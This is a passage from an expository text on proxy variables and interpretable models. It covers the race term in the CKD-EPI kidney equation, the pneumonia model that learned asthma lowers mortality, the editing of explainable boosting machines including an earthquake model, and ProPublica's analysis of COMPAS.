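where eGFR is the estimated rate in millilitres per minute. The version for women has slightly different constants. Taking logarithms turns the product into a linear score, in which the coefficient for being Black is 0.148, the logarithm of 1.159.

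A 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 has an estimated kidney function of 18.0 if he is not Black and 20.9 (18.0 × 1.159) if he is.

The difference matters because a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once the estimate is 20 or less, under the rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system (OPTN, 2025). Of two men with the same blood test, one could start waiting at once, while the other, whose estimate was raised by the race factor, had to wait for his kidneys to get worse. His estimate without the factor would have to fall to 17.3 before the adjusted figure reached 20. If it fell by 2 a year, he would reach the threshold about 16 months after the other man.

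### Why the equation had a term for race

CKD-EPI fitted the equation to 8,254 people from ten studies that had measured GFR directly. Among people of the same age, sex and creatinine level, measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in the others. An equation without a race term would therefore have underestimated GFR for Black participants and overestimated it for everyone else.

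The developers used age, sex and race as proxy variables, which stood in for unmeasured influences on creatinine other than the kidneys. They said the main one was muscle mass, and did not think that race itself changed filtration. They were in effect using omitted-variable bias deliberately, since they wanted the race coefficient to absorb the effect of muscle. Sex serves the same purpose and has a larger effect. At the creatinine levels in the formula above, a woman's estimate is about 25% lower than that of a man of the same age.

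They also tried adding weight, diabetes and previous transplants, none of which improved the estimates much. Their data on muscle mass were incomplete, so they could not test the explanation directly.

### The case against the coefficient

Race is a crude variable. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* describes it as a sociopolitical category that people define inconsistently, and calls its usefulness outside the United States unclear. The equation also allows only two answers, so a patient with one Black parent and one white parent gets either the full 15.9% adjustment or none of it, depending on which box somebody ticks.

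The evidence for a biological cause was weaker than the coefficient's three decimal places suggest. Hsu, Yang and colleagues tested the muscle explanation in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (2021), using data from 1,248 patients with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. The race coefficient in their data was 12.8%. If race stood in for muscle, adding body measurements to the model should have brought the coefficient close to zero.

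| What the model includes besides creatinine, age and sex | Race coefficient |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 12.8% |
| Fat-free body mass | 12.4% |
| Height | 12.0% |
| Creatinine in a day's urine | 10.7% |
| Phase angle, an electrical measure of body composition | 10.5% |
| The best combination of such measurements | 8.7% |

About two thirds of the effect remained. Measurements of this kind are imprecise, and better ones might explain more, but fat-free mass accounted for almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues also ruled out an older idea, that the kidneys of Black patients secrete less creatinine into the urine. They found that the percentage of a patient's African ancestry, taken from genetic markers, worked as well as race in the equation. Median African ancestry was 82.6% among Black participants and 0.2% among the others, so ancestry and race carried nearly the same information. The finding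 therefore doesn't show a genetic cause, since social or economic differences could produce the same pattern.

The coefficient also varied between studies. The previous standard equation, from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, raised estimates for Black patients by 21.2%. This variation isn't necessarily evidence against a real difference, because the studies enrolled different kinds of patients, but it makes any one number hard to defend as a fact about Black people in general.

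Critics worried most that the race term would delay care. According to The Alliance, an American organ donation group, the term could make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than they were and postpone the start of waiting time for a transplant. A doctor who relied on the higher estimate might also have diagnosed kidney disease later.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the race coefficient pointed to comparisons with measured GFR. When Hsu and colleagues left race out of their creatinine equation, it underestimated GFR in Black patients by a median of 4.0 ml per minute. With race included, the median error was 1.1, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of Black patients whose estimate came within 10% of the measured value rose from 31% to 42%. Hsu and colleagues thought race-based medicine did harm, but concluded that their data did not support taking race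 out of equations based on creatinine.

An estimate that is too low can also hurt a patient. Hsu and colleagues mention the diabetes drug metformin, which doctors stop when kidney function falls too far, and procedures that use contrast agents, which doctors may withhold.

In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, and that critics had ignored this.

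The two sides disagreed about which people should get the same estimate. An equation without a race term gives the same estimate to any two people of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. Adding the term gives people whose kidneys filter equally well roughly the same estimate, on average. As long as creatinine differs between the groups at the same GFR, no equation based on creatinine, age and sex can do both. A similar conflict arises in arguments about fairness in criminal risk scores.

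### How removing the term moved the error

Some hospitals dropped the race coefficient and calculated Black patients' GFR the same way as everyone else's. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that doing so nationally would put another 981,038 Black adults below a GFR of 60, the usual threshold for chronic kidney disease, and raise the share of Black adults below it from 5.8% to 10.4%.

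In 2021 CKD-EPI took a different approach. It went back to the same 8,254 people and fitted the same kind of regression without telling it anybody's race. For a man with a creatinine above 0.9, the result is

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \left(\frac{\text{creatinine}}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

A simplified calculation shows what refitting does. Suppose that a share $p$ of the people in the data are Black and that race is unrelated to the other inputs. The regression can no longer add 0.148 to the logarithm for Black people alone, so it adds the average, $0.148p$, for everybody. Compared with the old equation, estimates change by these factors:

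$$\text{non-Black: } e^{0.148p} \qquad \text{Black: } e^{-0.148(1-p)}$$

In CKD-EPI's data, 31.5% of the participants were Black, so $p = 0.315$, and estimates rise by about 5% for non-Black people and fall by about 10% for Black people. The whole correction would have fallen on Black patients if nobody in the data had been Black, and on the other patients if everybody had been. A hospital that just deletes the factor also puts the whole correction on Black patients. The ratio between the two factors is 1.159 in every case.

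CKD-EPI confirmed the pattern by varying the weight of Black participants from 0 to 100%. The error in each group changed, but the difference between the groups did not. The other coefficients also changed slightly. For example, Black participants were on average eight years older than the rest, so the age term absorbed some of the missing race effect, and the estimate now falls slightly less with each year of age.

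The group then tested the equations on 4,050 people from 12 studies, including 579 Black people. The table shows the median error in millilitres per minute and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Within 30%, Black / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% / 89.5% |
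| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% / 86.5% |

In this test, the old equation overestimated GFR in Black participants, as its critics had said, and the true difference between the groups seems to have been smaller than 15.9%. Differences in how the studies measured GFR may explain some of that error. When CKD-EPI adjusted for them, the old equation was accurate for Black participants and slightly underestimated GFR in the others, but the gap between the groups stayed the same.

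Refitting the equation replaced an overestimate for Black participants with an underestimate of about the same size, and introduced an overestimate for everyone else. The gap between the two groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to about 7.5. However, the share of estimates within 30% of the true value became more equal. With the old equation, that share was more than four percentage points lower for Black participants than for the rest, and with the new one the difference almost disappears. Someone who wants equal treatment could cite the first result against the new equation or the second in its favor.

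Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so this test can't show how accurate either equation is for Black patients whose estimates are near the transplant threshold of 20.

The effect on individuals is easier to work out. The 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 now has an estimate of 19.3 whatever his race. If he is Black, he can now start waiting for a kidney. For a white man of the same age with a creatinine of 3.3, the estimate rose from 19.4 under the old equation to 20.7 under the new one, so he now qualifies later.

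The new equation is also projected to take a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease away from far more people than it gives one to, largely because the non-Black population is so much bigger. Using a national health survey, CKD-EPI projected that the number of Black adults with the disease would rise from 4.56 to 5.18 million and the number of other adults with it would fall from 25.17 to 22.02 million. Williams cites a much higher projection, in which 5.51 million non-Black adults lose the diagnosis.

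### Replacing the proxy with a second blood test

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter from the blood, and its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu and colleagues compared Black and non-Black patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR, and found that cystatin C levels differed by 0.03% and creatinine levels by 10.7%. An equation with cystatin C, age and sex was off by a median of only 0.3 in both groups, and adding race did not improve it.

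A laboratory can also measure both creatinine and cystatin C. In CKD-EPI's 2012 equation, which uses both, the race factor was 1.080 instead of 1.159, so adding cystatin C accounted for about half of the difference previously attributed to race. When the group refitted that equation without race in 2021, the median estimate was 0.1 too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for the others. The estimates were within 30% of the measured value for over 90% of participants in both groups, which none of the equations with creatinine alone achieved.

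People who questioned the coefficient and people who defended it largely agreed on this point. A measurement less affected by factors unrelated to kidney function needs less correction, so the choice between two sets of errors matters less. But the cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test, and laboratories still had to standardise it. Hsu and colleagues expected the price to fall if doctors used it widely.

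### What the task force chose

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' professional body, set up a joint task force in July 2020. According to the American Society of Nephrology (2021), the task force worked for ten months and narrowed 26 possible approaches to five. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the criteria, which included accuracy against measured GFR, diversity of the people in the data, availability of the tests and consequences for patients.

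The task force published its final report in September 2021. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, made three recommendations:

- All American laboratories should immediately adopt the creatinine equation refitted without race.
- Laboratories and doctors should make cystatin C testing more common, routine and prompt.
- Funders should pay for research into better ways of measuring and estimating GFR without race.

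*A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* supports its first recommendation partly by arguing that the new equation's possible harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group. The test results partly support this, since the errors of 3.6 and 3.9 are nearly equal in size. But one is an underestimate and the other an overestimate, and these have different consequences. An underestimate leads to an earlier diagnosis or place on the waiting list, but it can also prevent a patient from getting a drug or a scan.

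Delgado, who co-chaired the task force, said its approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". That description is fair, because accuracy alone could not have settled the decision. Four of the task force's members had also helped develop the new equation, so they knew its errors well but were not independent judges of it.

### Giving back waiting time

The transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function on 27 July 2022. According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses American transplant data, transplant programmes had to look from 5 January 2023 for Black candidates whose estimate had been above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. If a programme could document this, the network moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that estimate.

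The correction was possible because the race term was a separate factor in a public formula. A programme could recalculate a result from 2015 without repeating the test. Often it didn't need to recalculate at all. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive, a medical news site, that laboratory reports before 2021 typically printed two values, one for Black patients and one for everybody else. Good Morning America interviewed a patient named Evans, who had been waiting since April 2019 and learned that her start date should have been in 2015.

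In the policy's first year, about 32% of Black candidates' listings received a waiting-time correction, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. The best evidence on results comes from a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. They compared transplant rates before and after the policy, using data from January 2022 to June 2025, according to Mass General Brigham's *National policy associated with increased kidney transplants for Black patients*. More than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

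HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) notes that the study was quasi-experimental. Nobody assigned the policy at random, so other changes in the same years may have contributed to the increase. Lapid of Reuters adds that transplant rates did not change significantly for other candidates. That is reassuring, but moving some candidates up a waiting list does not increase the supply of kidneys, and a small loss spread over a much larger group would be hard to detect.

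The gain may have been temporary. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Garimella says the rise has flattened because the policy made up for a past disadvantage and that correction is now complete. The article gives no rates to support this, but one would expect a one-time correction to have this effect. He thinks the harder problem is getting onto the waiting list, which depends on money and other circumstances that no kidney equation includes.

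### The choice that the numbers left open

Because the race term was visible in the equation, critics could identify it, Hsu and colleagues could test the usual explanation for it, and CKD-EPI could calculate how removing it would change each group's estimates. People still had to decide which group's estimates should be wrong, and whether they should be too high or too low.

According to *CYSTATIN C*, the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation but does not report separate values for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of the population in Europe than in the United States. In CKD-EPI's test, that version was accurate for non-Black participants and 7.1 too low for Black participants. The American choice roughly halves the error for Black patients but introduces one for other patients.

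For most people, the choice of equation doesn't change the diagnosis. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the 2009 equation, including its race term, with the 2021 equation in a multiethnic European population. Both gave the same result on whether someone had chronic kidney disease in about 99% of cases. The results differed for people near a threshold, where a few units can determine whether someone gets a drug or starts waiting for a kidney.

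Race data are still needed even though the equation no longer uses race. Transplant candidates can get their waiting time corrected only if the network has them registered as Black, and researchers need the same information to check whether an equation is wrong more often for one group. Khazanchi and colleagues warn that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the national kidney disease registry would make unequal access to transplants harder to track.

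## Pneumonia: a model in which asthma lowered the risk of death

An American pneumonia project in the 1990s produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The rule accurately described the data, but everyone who read it could see that it was dangerous. It therefore didn't cause years of argument, as the race coefficient in the kidney equation did.

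Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Doctors wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. The Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether a computer could tell the two groups apart. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes data on 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 of more than 250 recorded findings as inputs, including age, other diseases, blood tests and chest X-ray results. The team trained each method on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

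### A rule that surprised the doctors

One of the methods, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), produced if-then rules. A program generated a large set of candidate rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, the patient is high risk", and a second program selected the most useful ones. When rules disagreed about a patient, the method used the prediction whose rules had the greater total strength. It classified patients whom no rule covered as high risk.

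The second program could treat a death in the low-risk group as a worse error than a survivor in the high-risk group. When both errors counted equally, the rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but only because they put almost everyone in the low-risk group, including 422 of the 451 who died. When a death in the low-risk group counted 30 times as much, accuracy fell to 45%. The rules then put 1,521 patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died, which was about the 1% death rate the doctors wanted.

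The 1995 paper does not print the asthma rule. The story comes from Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural network and recounted it in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). He says the team asked the doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. The doctors thought this care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

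### Treatment as the omitted variable

None of the 46 inputs records the treatment a patient received. The formula for omitted-variable bias shows how this omission can reverse the apparent effect of asthma. Suppose asthma adds 6 percentage points to the risk of death and early intensive care removes 10. If 90% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients get this care, asthma appears to change the risk by $6 - 10 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = -2$ points.

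In the earlier drug example, severity influenced the dose. Here asthma influences the treatment, so −2 correctly measures the total effect of asthma in hospitals that treat asthmatics this way. Caruana points out that an insurer could use that figure to decide how much money to set aside. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs the +6, because the patient won't get intensive care at home.

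Ambrosino and colleagues had data only on hospital patients, so their rules could identify people for home treatment only if those who rarely died in hospital would not die more often at home. They had already stated this assumption, which fails for asthma, and planned to check it with data that included outpatients. Even those data might not have helped with asthma, since doctors who consider asthmatics high risk will send few of them home. Researchers also could not send asthmatics home at random to find out. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, lists among the project's lessons that it would be unethical to collect the correct data for asthma.

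The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it was their judgement and not a measurement. Caruana says asthmatics "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care, but gives no figures on the care they received.

### Why the team set the neural network aside

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. It had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but its lead was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by using each to select the patients most likely to survive, from 10% to 60% of the total. The death rates in the selected groups were all within one percentage point of each other. On these data, the team lost little accuracy by choosing a simpler model.

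The team assumed, without examining the network directly, that it had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that it had "certainly" learned the pattern, while Caruana is "pretty sure" in a later account. The inference is strong because logistic regression learned the same pattern from the same patients. The team could have tested it by switching asthma on and off in each patient's record and comparing the network's predictions.

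The team knew they could fix the asthma problem by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing the asthma input, or relabelling every asthmatic in the data as having died. But they worried that the network might have learned other patterns like this one. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. Testing the network one input at a time would have found some of these patterns, but not necessarily all. The team chose logistic regression instead, because they could change its weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

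The readable rules did not capture every pattern in the data either. According to Caruana, they included nothing about chest pain or heart disease, both of which also lowered the predicted risk in a later model. People can see only what a transparent model has learned, and a more flexible model trained on the same patients may have learned more.

### The 2015 model and how it chose its interaction terms

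Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the same patients' data in 2015 using a GAM with interaction terms, an early form of the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM starts by giving every patient the same score, then adds thousands of very small decision trees. Each tree uses one input and corrects a little of the remaining error. The sum of all the trees for age is the effect graph for age.

With 46 inputs there are $46 \times 45 / 2 = 1{,}035$ possible pairs, too many for anyone to inspect. The program first builds the best model it can without pairs and calculates the error that remains for each patient. It then ranks the pairs by how much of this error they could explain and adds the best ones to the model. It decides how many to add by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the training data and testing it on the rest. Here it added ten pairs, so the model had 56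 terms.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GAM with interactions | 0.857 |

The differences were small, but the readable model was at least as accurate as the black boxes. Most of its advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of its curves. For the logistic model, medical experts had divided each continuous input into ranges, such as 64 to 68 and 69 to 72 for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained the readable model on the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

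One of the ten interactions was between age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest adults, perhaps because some of them had had cancer since childhood. Separate curves for age and cancer cannot represent this pattern, because age affects risk in opposite directions in the two groups.

Interactions also make the single curves harder to interpret, because part of the effect of age can be assigned to either the age curve or a joint term without changing the predictions. In his slides, Caruana compares this to writing $10x$ as $5x + 5x$ or as $100x - 90x$. The program puts as much of the effect as possible into the single curves.

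### What the graphs revealed

The asthma graph showed the same pattern as the rule from the 1990s. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that this was also because these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. They said both terms needed further investigation before anyone changed them.

The 2015 paper calls the chest pain input "history of chest pain", which suggests a patient with heart trouble who already sees doctors regularly. In the list that Cooper and colleagues published for the same data, the input is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. Such pain might also send people to a doctor sooner, but one can infer little from it about their earlier medical care. Anyone checking the input's effect against domain knowledge would first have to find out what the hospitals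 had recorded.

In the heart-rate graph, risk was high for rates of 10 to 30 and above 125, and flat between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and that 91% had a rate of 0. As Cooper and colleagues had documented, the database stored both normal and missing values as 0, and it treated rates up to 124 as normal. If a hospital entered a true heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the graph that wasn't based on any patients' data. To get a sensible prediction, the hospital would have to enter 0 for a patient with a normal heart rate.

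The age graph suggested that the model might be missing a variable. Risk was flat from 18 to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86 and a dip above 100. Many Americans retired at about 65, which could have changed their activity, their insurance and how soon they saw a doctor. Caruana concludes in his slides that the model should have an input for retirement. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be chance. Caruana and colleagues suggest training the model on other samples to see whether the jump appears again. The dip above 100 is probably chance, because the data include very few people of that age.

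### Repairing the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues propose that a user repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the score. Because the model adds its terms together, neither change affects the other graphs.

The difficulty is deciding how far to raise the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asthma term is −0.3 and an asthmatic patient's total score is −2.5. The logistic formula converts this score to a risk.

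| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 0, deleted | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| +0.5, redrawn | −1.7 | 15.4% |
| +1.0, redrawn | −1.2 | 23.1% |

Deleting the asthma term treats asthma as harmless, which the doctors did not believe. Redrawing the term requires a number for the risk of untreated asthmatics, which the data do not contain. As in the drug example, the test set can't help, because its patients received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so the original term of −0.3 will usually look best on it.

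Deleting the asthma term also leaves some of asthma's effect in place. The model also uses the number of diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten diseases counted, according to the list in Cooper and colleagues' paper. The 2015 graph shows that having none of them lowers the predicted risk. An asthmatic with no other illness therefore still gets a slightly higher risk score than a similar patient without asthma. Doctors would want the score to be higher, but nobody chose the size of the increase.

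Retraining the model without asthma as an input would be worse. The protective effect of treatment would remain in the data, and the model could attribute it to inputs that tend to occur with asthma, such as wheezing. The model might then give wheezing asthmatics a low risk again, with no asthma graph to reveal the problem. Caruana therefore advises keeping such inputs during training and editing their effects afterwards.

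*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool to make this editing easier. Doctors and data scientists can select part of an effect graph and drag it, smooth it or force it to rise. In the paper's pneumonia example, a doctor replaces the uneven stretch between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual increase. To force a curve to rise, the tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls, giving more weight to values based on more patients. If neighbouring age groups of 100, 100 and 300 patients have scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25, the score falls between the last two groups, so the tool replaces both scores with their weighted average, 0.275.

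After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone or for a chosen group. It also shows which other inputs are unusual among the affected cases, keeps a history of the changes, and lets users undo them. These features help people notice when an edit has unexpected effects. They cannot show that a repair to the asthma term was correct, because the accuracy figures come from patients who received the usual care. Smoothing out the jump at age 86 can also remove evidence that doctors treated people over 85 differently, if they did.

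### Correcting an earthquake model

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) made this kind of repair and measured its drawbacks in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. Lateral spreading happens when wet soil loses its strength in an earthquake and slides sideways, often towards a river. They trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground had moved at least 0.3 metres at 3,055 of them. The model's inputs were groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, distance to the nearest river, and slope, and it had an interaction term for each of the ten possible pairs.

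Two of its effects contradicted physics. Groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface lowered the predicted chance of spreading, although shallow groundwater soaks more of the soil and should raise it. Very strong shaking, above 0.51 times the acceleration of gravity, also lowered the predicted chance. The joint term for these two inputs lowered the prediction further, with a score of −0.7 where the shaking was strong and the groundwater shallow.

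Hsiao and colleagues traced these effects to small numbers of unusual sites. Only 21 training sites had groundwater shallower than 0.7 metres, and the ground had spread at 2 of them. Only 35 had both strong shaking and groundwater shallower than 1.2 metres, and the ground had spread at 2 of those. They suspect the cause is a missing variable, soil type. If most of these sites had firm soil, the model could fit them only by giving shallow water and strong shaking the wrong effects. Without soil data, they could not test this.

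They corrected the curves by hand. For groundwater and shaking, they selected the parts of each curve that agreed with physics and replaced the original with a smooth S-shaped curve fitted to those parts. An S-shaped curve can only rise or only fall, and it levels off at both ends. This shape did not fit the curve for distance to the river, where the score dropped sharply just beyond 0.1 kilometres, so they drew a step instead. The step made physical sense to them because soil slides towards an open riverbank, and farther away there is no bank to slide towards.

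After the researchers corrected the single curves, the joint terms still contained wrong effects. For each pair of corrected inputs, they added the two new curves together and rescaled the sum to the range of the old joint term. They compared the old and new terms on a grid of 900 cells and replaced the old values only where the two differed by more than 40% of that range. For groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the grid. They didn't correct elevation because it has no clear physical link to spreading, even though its joint term with shaking had the largest influence on the original model's predictions.

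| Measure on test sites | Original EBM | Corrected EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False positives, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| False negatives, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The loss of accuracy is fairly large, although Hsiao and colleagues call it acceptable. The drop in AUC is twice the gap between the original EBM and the best black box they tried, which had an AUC of 0.92. The corrections fixed the predictions for 56 test sites but introduced errors at 109 others.

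One prediction that became wrong after the correction was for site 2639, which is 90 metres from the river and shook hard but did not spread. The original model got it right mainly because the joint term for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7. In the corrected model, that term contributes +3.2. The researchers consider the new reasoning better and think the original model was right for the wrong physical reason.

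Their view is easier to defend for a future earthquake somewhere else than for Christchurch. In the pneumonia case, using the model would change who gets treatment, so the test data cannot show what would happen to the patients sent home. Using the earthquake model would not change how the ground behaves. If soil type explains the odd effects, they act as a rough substitute for it that works in Christchurch, and removing them makes predictions there worse. In a city with different soil, the substitute could mislead and the corrected model might do better. Tests on another earthquake, or soil data from Christchurch, would help settle the question.

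### Constraints during training

A builder can also impose domain knowledge while the model is learning. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) presents a GAM whose curves consist of smoothly joined pieces. The builder can require a curve to only rise or only fall, and can choose which way it bends. Before adjusting a curve, the program checks that the result would satisfy these conditions. Salvadé and Hillel argue that this is better than changing a finished model, because the program can search for the most accurate model that obeys the constraints. The other curves can also adjust to the constrained one, which doesn't happen when a curve is edited after training.

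They tested the method on 81,086 trips in London, predicting whether people walked, cycled, drove or took public transport. They measured error with cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people actually did. It was 0.6734 without constraints, 0.6792 when the curves had to be smooth and longer or more expensive trips could only make a mode less attractive, and 0.6757 when the bends were fixed as well. These errors correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 51.0%, 50.7% and 50.9% for the chosen mode.

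This loss is far smaller than in the earthquake study, but the two results do not show that constraints are better than edits. Most of the London curves already had roughly the expected shape, while the Christchurch data contradicted physics in some places. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same data. Hsiao and colleagues could have done this, since EBMs also let a builder require a curve to only rise or only fall.

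Whether to constrain a model during training or edit it afterwards depends on why the effect looks wrong. If an age curve dips above 100 because the data include very few people that old, a constraint works well, because there is no real effect for other inputs to pick up. The asthma pattern is real, so a constraint would cause the same problem as removing the input. Suppose a logistic regression is constrained so that asthma cannot lower the score. Without the constraint, the asthma coefficient would be negative, so the best permitted value is exactly zero. The other coefficients then take the values they would have without asthma in the model, and wheezing can pick up the effect of treatment. Caruana's advice to train first and edit afterwards is safer in this case.

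Constraints can also fail when a model has interaction terms. Caruana warns in his slides that if a builder forces the age curve to be smooth but leaves the interaction terms free, training will move the jagged part of the effect into those terms. The age graph then looks sensible, but the predictions stay much the same.

### When the domain knowledge is wrong

Salvadé and Hillel expected an extra minute of travel to matter less on a long trip than on a short one. Their data did not support this for buses and trains, so they required the curves for those modes to show an extra minute mattering more on a long trip. If they had imposed their original assumption without checking it against the data, the graphs for buses and trains would have looked as they expected, and a reader would have had no reason to question the graphs.

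The builder should therefore fit the model without constraints first and publish its graphs next to the constrained ones. A large loss of accuracy under the constraints is a warning that the data conflict with the expert's view, although it doesn't show which is right. In Christchurch, 33 of the 35 training sites with strong shaking and shallow groundwater did not spread. Hsiao and colleagues had good physical reasons to overrule the data from those sites, but if their theory had been mistaken, the same procedure could have discarded correct evidence.

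The doctors in the pneumonia project could also have been wrong about asthma. If so, raising its score would have kept some people in hospital who would have recovered at home. The doctors were willing to accept many such errors. Among the test patients, the rules classed 2,395 people who survived as high risk in order to keep deaths in the low-risk group to 15.

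## COMPAS: checking a risk score whose formula is secret

The doctors in the pneumonia project could object to the asthma rule because the team showed it to them. American courts have used a risk score called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Defendants cannot see its formula because the owner, Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, keeps it secret.

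The main COMPAS score predicts whether someone will commit a new offence within two years. A second score covers violent crime, and a third failure to appear in court. Each runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, while other authorities used them for sentencing and parole. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) described COMPAS as in use throughout the American justice system, but this does not establish how many courts still relied on it in 2025 or 2026.

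### What the company has disclosed

Staff collect 137 items about each defendant from an interview and from official records. The company's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violent score:

$$\text{score} = -w_1 \times \text{age} - w_2 \times \text{age at first arrest} + w_3 \times \text{violence} + w_4 \times \text{work and education} + w_5 \times \text{noncompliance}$$

The guide gives no values for the weights. The last three inputs are subscales, each built from several answers. The guide lists these answers but not the method for combining them.

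Outsiders could not agree on how many inputs COMPAS uses. Many researchers wrote that it used all 137 items. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this false and said that the risk assessment has "six inputs only", because most of the items concern a person's needs. The formula above has five terms, and its three subscales draw on 26 items. Some of the disagreement is over whether to count subscales or single answers, but nobody outside the company can settle the rest.

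Readers can object to an input even when the list of inputs is incomplete. One COMPAS question is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues consider this a direct proxy for poverty, but they could not find out how much the answer affects the score.

### ProPublica's regression

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained Broward County's scores through a public records request, kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They did not have the formula, so they fitted their own logistic regression to 6,172 of these people to predict whether a person had received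 a medium or high score.

| Input | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.308 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 |
| Black | 0.477 |
| Current charge is a misdemeanour | −0.311 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 |

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only 10%.

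The last line of the table shows that these coefficients are not the weights inside COMPAS. The coefficient for a new offence is larger than the one for race, but the company cannot have used an offence that had not happened yet. The likely explanation is omitted-variable bias, because ProPublica had no data on work, education or drug use, which may affect both the score and the chance of a new arrest. The race coefficient may also reflect these missing inputs. If so, they could still put Black defendants at a disadvantage, but the regression cannot identify them.

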